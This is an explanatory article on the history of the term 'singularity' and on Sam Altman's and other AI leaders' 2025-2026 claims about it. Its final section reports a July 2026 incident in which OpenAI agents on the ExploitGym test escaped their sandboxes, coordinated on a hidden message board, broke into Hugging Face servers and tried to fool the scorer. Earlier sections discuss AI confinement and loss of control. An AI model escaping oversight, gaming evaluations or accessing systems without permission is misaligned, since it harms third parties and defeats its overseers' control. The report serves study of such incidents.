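# Sam Altman's July 2026 claim that humanity is in the singularity

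## What "singularity" meant from the 1950s to 2025

On 25 July 2026 the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that the remark drew new attention to a term people once associated mostly with science fiction.

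In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the singularity usually means, roughly, a point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that people can no longer predict or steer it. The writers who shaped the idea each used a narrower definition, and Altman's claim could be true under one and false under another. The journalists who covered his remark also disagreed on the meaning. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the singularity as the point where AI surpasses humans, while Max Zahn, in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), described it as the point where the technology can improve itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives who use the word had defined it.

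### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Later writers trace the word to a sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on early electronic computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technological progress and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that the trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

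That sentence does not mention thinking machines. It is also Ulam's summary of a talk, so accounts such as Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* go too far in printing it as von Neumann's own words. Both men were mathematicians and may have meant "essential singularity" technically. In complex analysis, it is a point near which a function does not approach any single value, not even infinity. Ulam did not explain the phrase, and the only criterion a reader can take from him is a break in continuity.

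In 1951, without using the word "singularity", Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, partly because they could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits". In the same passage, quoted by Transpolitica, he said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of such ideas, the statistician I. J. Good first described a mechanism by which this could happen in 1959.

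Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) named this mechanism an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and he believed human survival depended on building it early. He also wrote of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", so his claim was already about the limits of prediction as well as the speed of progress.

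Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to this prospect in a 1983 magazine article and set out the idea at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He defined the event as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Without that, he wrote, faster technology would bring only a glut of riches, and he thought von Neumann had still been talking about that kind of normal progress. Vinge called the event a singularity because, once it happens, the models people use to think about the future stop working and "a new reality rules". He compared the change to the gap between animals and people. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials far faster still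 would leave people roughly where animals are now.

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arise in a computer, in a large network together with its users, in people with very close links to their machines, or in people whose brains biologists had improved. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. If he was wrong, he wrote, engineers would fail to automate the growing complexity of hardware design, performance would level off in the early 2000s, and people would enjoy a golden age of very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up".

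The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word and changed its meaning. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) described a future period, rather than an instant, in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil defined the singularity most precisely in a Q&A published alongside the book, as the stage when technical progress is so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". He dated it to 2045, about sixteen years after his date for human-level AI, and expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

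The word "unenhanced" is important because Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, through tiny robots in the bloodstream and brain, until no distinction between the two remained. People who had merged would presumably keep up. Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil expected the human era to continue, with people in a different physical form.

The date is the weakest part of Kurzweil's scheme. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues that nothing in particular should happen when hardware reaches a billion times the power of all human brains, and that the advances he forecast for the early 2030s would already be disruptive enough. The figure could serve as an upper bound on when something drastic should have happened.

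Kurzweil also believed that the process had started, writing in 2005, "We are now in the early stages of this transition." He described a smooth curve that would look like a rupture only to people who stayed as they were. Quiroz-Gutierrez, however, contrasts Kurzweil's singularity, which he treats as an unmistakable break, with the gradual transformation that Altman described in a June 2025 blog post.

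### Chalmers's version of the argument

These authors mostly asserted that an intelligence explosion would follow once machines were clever enough. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rewrote the reasoning as premises and a conclusion, so that an opponent would have to say which step fails. He first distinguished several uses of the word, from the loose sense of ever-faster change with unpredictable results to the very strict sense of a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers took the core meaning to be Good's explosion, with or without infinity. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, describes this as a rapid increase to superintelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones.

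His argument needs three grades of machine. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
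3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

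For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, and that engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people reach AI. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level minds, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Copying a brain more accurately wouldn't produce a smarter mind either. Engineers can keep improving a learning algorithm, however, and he thought that AI would either come from an extendible method like this or help people find one.

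The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. If the first AI+ system can build a successor that exceeds it by as much as it exceeds its own maker, and each successor can do the same, the sequence reaches superintelligence after enough steps. This works only if more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial one in the argument.

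It could fail because intelligence might have a ceiling, cleverer systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish. Chalmers illustrated diminishing returns with a 10 percent gain that yields only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent. If every generation is instead 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting system. If the gains halve each time, each generation still improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, so there is no explosion.

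Another criticism concerns how the argument measures intelligence. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET after hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, said that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but the definitions assume a scale on which any two minds can be compared, and Chalmers conceded that the argument could fail on a different scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore offered a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. His examples were programming ability for the first and a specific kind of reasoning for the second. Whether wisdom or happiness would also rise is a separate question,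 and he was doubtful about happiness.

In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

### Exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity

Kurzweil's case rests on exponential growth, while the very strict sense of "singularity" requires growth of another kind. People often run the two together.

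Let x stand for some capability, say the speed of computers. Growth is exponential when the rate of increase is proportional to x:

dx/dt = g·x, so that x(t) = x0·e^(gt)

Here x0 is the starting level, g is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. The time x takes to double is about 0.69/g, which is the same at every point on the curve. Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where a trend suddenly becomes noticeable. But where an exponential curve seems to bend depends on the graph's vertical scale, and on a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line.

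His own parable of the lily pads shows why exponential growth can look dramatic. The pads double every few days, and a lake with less than 1 percent of its surface covered is full seven doublings later. The pads keep doubling at the same rate throughout, but the last weeks look dramatic because the lake has a fixed size. In the same way, AI could improve exponentially and pass a level that matters a great deal, such as the ability of the best human researchers, without any singularity in the curve.

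Now suppose that each gain raises the rate of further gains more than in proportion:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+ε), with ε greater than 0

The solution is x(t) = (x0^(−ε) − ε·k·t)^(−1/ε). The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(ε·k·x0^ε), where x becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Kurzweil illustrates this with y = 1/x, which grows without bound as x approaches zero.

Under this equation, each doubling takes only 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. If ε is about 0.51, each doubling takes 70 percent as long as the last. Starting from 12 months, the doublings then take 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months. With a constant doubling time of 12 months, the same 40 months bring 3.3 doublings, a tenfold rise.

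| Months elapsed | Shrinking doubling times | Constant 12-month doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.0 | 2 times the start | 2 times the start |
| 20.4 | 4 times | 3.2 times |
| 33.3 | 32 times | 6.8 times |
| 38.9 | 1,024 times | 9.4 times |
| 39.97 | about 1 million times | 10.1 times |

For most of the first two years, the columns are close enough that a noisy measurement could hide the difference. Almost all of the divergence comes at the end.

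Shrinking doubling times produce a singularity only if they shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If the doublings took 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on (the nth doubling taking 12/n months), the total time would grow without limit, so x would be finite on every date. That pattern is roughly the "double" exponential growth that Kurzweil reported for computing, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He wrote that growth rates would look essentially vertical by mid-century but "will still be finite".

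The best-known scenario in which the sum stays finite concerns speed. Chalmers credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In this scenario, computing speed doubles with every two years of work by designers who are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is four years, and the equation is the one above with ε equal to 1. Chalmers called this a speed explosion and pointed out that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, because machines could get faster without getting smarter, or the reverse.

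No real quantity can follow such a curve to the end. The equation stops describing anything at the point where it reaches infinity, and a real curve has to bend before then. In the 40-month example, the twentieth doubling takes about ten hours and the fortieth about half a minute. The hundredth would take some 15 billionths of a second, in which light travels less than five metres, so a signal could not cross a large data centre before the capability had doubled again. Chalmers noted that a finite supply of energy would also rule out endless growth, even if relativity and quantum mechanics turned out to be wrong.

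This objection to the singularity is weaker than it may look. Chalmers thought human brains were unlikely to be near the physical limits, which would leave much room for growth above human level. His argument also doesn't require infinite growth, since a hundred or so steps would be enough if they added up to superintelligence.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the curve never reaches infinity, the length of this period is what matters to the people living through it.

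Vinge leaned towards a fast transition. He thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and he asked what the world would be like a month or two afterwards, "or a day or two". He cited the novelist Greg Bear, who had imagined the main changes happening in hours. Transpolitica allows at most a decade for the transition. Kurzweil's dates leave about sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. Chalmers thought it reasonable to expect each step to take years, though his argument required only that each happen within decades.

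The growth laws do not correspond neatly to these positions. If "far beyond" means a thousandfold rise, or about ten doublings, it takes ten years with a constant doubling time of 12 months and a little over three years in the 40-month example. With a constant doubling time of one week, it takes only ten weeks, even though this growth is exponential and does not lead to a singularity. A slow takeoff can end in the same place as a fast one, but it gives people more time to notice and correct mistakes.

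Fast-takeoff stories usually assume that design is the bottleneck and that machine designers can remove it. But the cycle can shrink from two years to one year to six months only if everything that goes into a new processor speeds up along with the design work. Factories, experiments and electricity supply don't, at least at first, and anything that stays slow eventually limits the speed of the whole cycle. Chalmers had a related doubt about the early stages. He thought software, particularly finding the right algorithms, held AI back more than hardware did, so he put little trust in dates extrapolated from hardware trends.

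### Runaway progress, prediction and control

Someone who says the singularity has arrived may mean that machines have begun runaway self-improvement, that nobody can foresee what comes next, or that people have lost control. Vinge believed all three and wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Kurzweil accepted the runaway but thought much of it could be predicted. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule in a gas, he argued, yet the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole gas very well. Similarly, nobody can say which company or design will win, but the overall power of information technology follows a smooth trend. The comparison supports forecasts of quantity, such as how much computation a thousand dollars will buy. It gives little support for predicting the things Vinge had in mind, because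 we can know how much a superhuman mind can compute without knowing what it will think of or want.

A runaway need not mean a loss of control. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Quotations often leave out that condition. Vinge reports that the engineer Eric Drexler thought people could confine such machines physically or build rules into them, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge disagreed. He argued that a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly would, over some years of the prisoner's own time, surely hit on helpful advice that happened to lead to freedom. He also expected that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, so competitors would prefer the dangerous kind. He may be right, but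 his conclusion depends on these further arguments about confinement and competition, and does not follow simply from machines designing better machines. Chalmers's defeaters also leave room for human control, since they allow for people who could have an intelligence explosion and decide to prevent it.

Even without intelligent machines, people can lose the ability to predict what will happen. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote in 1873 about "singular points", where an influence too small to notice decides between very different outcomes. His examples, which Transpolitica reprints, include a spark that sets a forest alight and a word that starts a war. Ulam's sentence also belongs here, because its only condition is that technology and ways of life change quickly enough.

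People can lose control of technological progress while the future is still easy to predict. Vinge argued that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. People can lose control in this way before any machine has improved another.

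## How Altman and other AI leaders used the word before July 2026

In December 2017, two years after co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *The Merge*, that progress towards superhuman intelligence "probably cannot be stopped", a view he shared with Vinge. He believed that any scientific advance eventually happens unless the laws of physics rule it out, so people would sooner or later build machines smarter than themselves.

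### From "the merge" back to "the singularity"

The post discussed when people and machines would merge, or when AI or a genetically enhanced species would surpass ordinary people. Altman wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley fell between 2025 and 2075. He said people used to call this the singularity, but he thought many now avoided the name because the prospect had come to feel real and uncomfortable, and perhaps also because the word implies a single moment, while the merge looked gradual.

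Altman believed the merge with AI was already "a few years in". *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), reports that he had said much the same in a 2016 interview. As evidence, Altman argued that phones told people what to do, social media feeds determined how they felt and search engines decided what they thought, and that no one person understood the algorithms behind all this any longer. He wrote that he had found himself getting "extremely addicted to the internet".

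These examples show that software can hold people's attention and influence their choices, but not that intelligence is growing faster in people or machines. In a reply that same month, Hudson (2017) doubted that the merge had started and objected that Altman had changed the subject from machines improving so quickly that predicting the future becomes pointless, the traditional idea, to human intelligence speeding up. Altman's version assumes that the machines will want to bring people along. This distinction separates his idea more clearly from Vinge's singularity than from Kurzweil's, since Kurzweil had always expected people to merge with their machines.

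Altman saw two possible outcomes. People could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system) and then die out, or they could successfully merge with it. The merge might involve electrodes in the brain, or just people becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He called the merge the "best-case scenario" because he expected two species that both wanted to dominate the planet to come into conflict. Torres writes that Altman's "best-case scenario" is enslavement and elimination, which is not how Altman used the phrase.

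He expected all this sooner than most people did, because computing hardware and the number of people working on AI were both growing exponentially, and "double exponential functions get away from you fast". But multiplying two exponentials only produces a faster exponential. If hardware doubles every two years and the workforce every three, their product doubles every 1.2 years, and that rate stays constant. A true double exponential requires the growth rate itself to grow. Altman did mention one way this could happen, in which people run AI on more computing power and the AI then works out how to build better chips.

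Altman returned to the word "singularity" in early January 2025, when he posted a six-word story on X, quoted in Fox Business's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025): "near the singularity; unclear which side." Here he again described the singularity as an event, though one that people might pass without noticing. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that by 20 January Altman was trying to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled person.

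The next month, Altman (2025) wrote in a post called *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, or I = log R. If R multiplies by ten every year, I rises by the same amount every year. Altman also observed that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. This makes a budget go further, but intelligence still rises linearly when spending grows exponentially. Under his rule, an intelligence explosion would need budgets that grow faster than exponentially. He argued that investment would continue because steady gains in intelligence have "super-exponential" economic value, though he gave no derivation of this.

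### What Altman claimed in *The Gentle Singularity*

*The Gentle Singularity*, which Altman published on 10 June 2025, opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary from inside which nothing can get out. The singularity lies further in, so the metaphor, taken literally, puts the singularity in the future but makes it unavoidable. Someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon, which fits Altman's remark that the approach to superintelligence was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

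Altman argued that the least likely part of the work was over, because the insights behind GPT-4 and o3, two OpenAI models, would "take us very far". He did not argue that the process had become unavoidable, and even if he was right, a war or a ban could still stop the work. Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, but Altman was more careful. He wrote that existing tools would help people create better AI systems, and that this was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code with full autonomy. He called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which implies that the full process, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones, will follow.

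Altman considered the feedback loop in research the most important. Scientists were saying that AI made them two or three times more productive, and AI researchers could use it to find better algorithms or new kinds of computing hardware, which would improve the AI again. If they could do a decade's research in a year, or in a month, he wrote, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". But those speed-ups, tenfold and 120-fold, are far larger than the scientists reported, and the scientists' figures were impressions of their own productivity.

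A fixed speed-up wouldn't produce runaway growth either. Research would go three times as fast and then continue at that speed. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to increase the speed-up again. Altman's logarithmic rule gives an idea of how strong this effect would have to be. Count better algorithms as extra resources, since they let the same computers do more, and suppose that the growth rate of R rises in proportion to I. Because I is the (natural) logarithm of R, the growth rate of R is also the speed at which I increases:

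dI/dt = c·I, so that I(t) = I0·e^(ct)

Here I0 is the starting intelligence and c is the strength of the loop. Intelligence grows exponentially and resources grow double-exponentially, but both are finite on every date. For either to become infinite on some date, the growth rate of R would have to rise more than in proportion to I. So AI could keep speeding up AI research a great deal without a singularity in the mathematical sense.

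In another loop, AI creates economic value, which pays for more infrastructure, which runs more AI. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a September 2025 post, Altman said he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and called more compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) "the literal key to increasing revenue". This loop works only as long as customers pay enough to keep investors interested.

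Robots and data centres would supply the remaining loops. Altman imagined people making the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", after which the robots would mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chip plants and data centres. As data centre construction is automated, he argued, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of electricity. He said the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand such queries costs about 3.4 cents.

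Altman said only that robots building robots were not "that far off". Manufacturers shipped about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by ForkLog. Even if shipments doubled every year, cumulative shipments from 2025 onward would not pass a million until 2030.

Altman called the singularity gentle because he expected people to adapt as it happened. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he wrote, meaning that people soon treat them as the minimum. He also wrote that technological progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve. But this description, like Kurzweil's "knee", fits every point on an exponential curve, so we can't use it to determine whether a takeoff began in 2025.

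Marcus complained, correctly, that Altman never defined the singularity in the essay. He also called the essay self-contradictory. Altman had written that the 2030s might not be "wildly different" in the most important ways, since people would still love their families and swim in lakes, but would probably be wildly different in other "still-very-important" ways. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, but almost any version of the 2030s would fit them. The two men had quarrelled in public when the essay came out. Futurism reported that Marcus commented within hours of publication, and that Altman replied that he respected Marcus's "commitment to the bit".

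Altman also wrote as though people could still foresee and steer what was coming. He made forecasts with dates, and he proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. If the singularity is the point at which prediction and control fail, he was describing a time before it.

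### His predictions for 2026 and 2027

Altman wrote that 2025 had brought agents that could do "real cognitive work". He wrote that 2026 "will likely" bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

The prediction for 2026 came true. That year, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which went beyond the predicted "novel insights". The statement about 2025 held best for programming. In April 2026, Altman said OpenAI was perhaps 10 percent of the way to making Codex, its coding agent, as useful for other computer work as it was for programming.

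The prediction for 2027 is not yet due, and Altman didn't say what would fulfill it. Industrial robots were doing tasks in the real world long before 2025, so on a loose reading his prediction had already come true. He more likely meant general-purpose robots. Buyers of humanoid robots in 2025 used them mainly for research and data collection, according to ForkLog, although some of the robots worked in logistics, manufacturing and the car industry.

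Altman suggested a harder test in September 2025, when he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that within a couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". He said this would start to feel like superintelligence (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, in *Fortune*). It is hard to show that people could not have made a discovery, because they might eventually solve a problem they have failed to solve for fifty years.

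### "Day 119" and the charge of bait-and-switch

Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, interviewed Altman at the company's annual conference on 29 April 2026. According to the transcript, *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), Collison said that Stripe had "kind of arbitrarily decided" that the singularity started on 1 January, which made the day of the interview day 119. Altman answered that "it does feel like we are somehow in the takeoff". He said "I won't fight it" about day 119, which he called a reasonable enough guess.

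Collison chose the new year because some of Stripe's business figures had begun to rise much faster around then, and he asked whether OpenAI had seen the same thing. Altman said models had become really good, especially at coding, "starting late last year, very early this year", and that every week now felt a little different from the one before. He thought the models had reached some threshold. When Collison asked why coding models had suddenly begun to work so well, Altman said OpenAI had wondered why several companies crossed the threshold at about the same time. He suggested better reasoning, more data and feedback from people using the models for code. He added that it is easier to pursue something vigorously once somebody has shown it is possible.

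This is evidence of fast improvement in one valuable skill, but it doesn't show that AI systems had begun to drive their own development. Altman mostly described how the takeoff felt. He also accepted a start date almost seven months after he had announced that the takeoff had started. Collison then raised the worry that AI companies would take over one industry after another in a runaway feedback loop. Altman replied that some AI companies wanted that but OpenAI did not. He wanted OpenAI to be an infrastructure provider, and said he would be happy with low margins forever if the business could be huge and fast-growing.

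Two days after the interview, on 1 May, Altman posted on X that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". He also said "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long term, because people would find new and more fulfilling work (Neowin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*). On 3 May, Marcus (2026), in *Altman's bait-and-switch*, reposted another X user's charge that Altman "basically admits" to "running a confidence game for years about this singularity stuff" and changes course when it becomes inconvenient. Neither quoted the statement they meant, but the 1 May post is the most likely, given its date and subject.

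The charge is partly fair. In 2017 Altman wrote that people would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a company that only makes tools. Two days after Marcus's piece, Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* that the change in Altman's message was "more evolution than revolution". Altman had warned in 2014 of "a new idle class", but in 2024 and 2025 he wrote that people would find new things to do. Smith also found signs of a wider change at OpenAI, whose 2026 statement of principles mentions AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the 2018 version. He suggested that the industry's growing unpopularity was one motive, and that OpenAI may have wanted to look friendlier than its rival Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept predicting mass job losses.

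The words "admits" and "confidence game" are too strong. Someone can want AI to help people and also believe that a takeoff has begun, and the post of 1 May contains no admission of having misled anyone. Altman did admit a mistake later that month, but it was about jobs, and he did not withdraw what he had said about the takeoff. In *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs predictions*, Rogelberg (2026) reported on 26 May that Altman said he had been wrong about AI's impact on white-collar work, and noted that both men's companies were considering stock-market listings.

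### Musk and Hassabis

After Altman's essay appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a similar claim, writing that his company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". The blogger prinz (2026), in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, thought others, including Elon Musk, had mindlessly copied Altman's ideas. Marcus said instead that Altman was imitating Musk, who by Marcus's account had talked like this in 2025 and as far back as 2017.

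Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, said outright that the singularity had arrived before Altman did. In early January 2026 he announced that it had begun and called 2026 its year, in two remarks that Electrek (2026) later quoted. By 7 January he had said much the same on the podcast *Moonshots*, where, according to LaPresse (2026), he described the singularity as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". Physicists distinguish a singularity from an event horizon, but if the two are treated as the same thing, Musk's claim that we have entered the singularity is very close to Altman's claim of June 2025.

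Musk was more cautious on 31 January. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had posted about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write to one another, and Musk replied, "Just the very early stages of the singularity." According to Fortune (2026), which reported the exchange that February, he added that people use much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. The agents' posts ranged from tips on automating Android phones to a bot's claim that it had a sister. They showed that agents could keep up a conversation, which takes much less ability than designing a better agent.

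Press accounts of Musk's July statement differ. In its 27 July article on Altman's remark, Fortune (2026) quoted Musk as writing "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), published on 6 August, quoted a longer version, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity," and dated it to the previous week. If both outlets were quoting the same post and Axios had the week right, Musk wrote it on 26 or 27 July, just after Altman's interview was released. If there were two posts, the earlier one could have come before the interview. Either way, Musk had already made the claim in January, more than six months before the interview.

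The first half of that statement is true but does little to support the second. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades, whereas Good's argument depends on a machine that is superhuman at designing machines. Musk's record is also a reason for caution. As Electrek pointed out, he predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025 and moved the date to 2026 when it didn't. He also had a financial interest in the claim, since his podcast remarks came as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round.

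Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, used a more modest image when he closed the main presentation at Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026, saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that "we debated it back and forth" before he used the line. He also told Axios, for *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, and that his confidence came from a growing sense that the industry had found the right technical approach.

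In a conversation at Stanford that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, Hassabis said that people would realise in ten years that they had already been in the foothills of the singularity when he spoke. This wording put the singularity itself in the future, and it is hard to test before the ten years are up. Marcus, who rejected Altman's and Musk's claims, called it "safer". Hassabis also expected AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. He called for regulation quick enough to keep up, because he feared that competition would push AI companies into a race to the bottom.

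### From an event to a process

Vinge used "singularity" for a sudden event, but by mid-2026 Altman and Musk were using it for something gradual that had already started. Altman kept changing the starting point. In 2017 he said the merge was already a few years old, in June 2025 he said the takeoff had started, and in April 2026 he was content to let Collison date the singularity from that January.

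Kurzweil had also described a gradual process that was already under way, but he said how it would end and in which year. Altman also described a gradual beginning but did not specify an end. That makes it easy both to announce that the singularity is under way and to change one's mind. In December 2026, Altman put humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026).

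## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, four days before *Relentless* released its interview with Altman, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No one had instructed the models to do this. Journalists soon connected the break-in with Altman's remark about the singularity, and critics replied that it did not prove there was one.

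### The test and the break-in

The models were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well AI can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to reach a hidden string of text, called the "flag". OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

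Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that 198 of them had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and while doing so they got onto the internet and found a place to leave each other messages.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved were running a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were running GPT-5.6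 Sol, which was already on sale. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

The models were looking for the answers to the test, as OpenAI first explained, but also for information about the scoring software. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to compute the flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper online, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw, and they wanted to fool the scorer. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the second check, so the agents could have had full marks without the attack, just by submitting the flags.

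It faded early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Six weeks of disclosures

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know whose model the system used. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model.

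OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July for what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". It named the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". On 28 July it explained that the second model was an internal prototype, although "pre-release" had suggested a product intended for customers. It also said that the models had used login details they found in public to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI first described the agents' message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

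The most damaging pages of the technical report, published on 26 August, cover the weeks before the attack. Agents had been leaving each other notes since 12 May. Late that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. Responders traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the software that hosted the board. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new board on 8 July.

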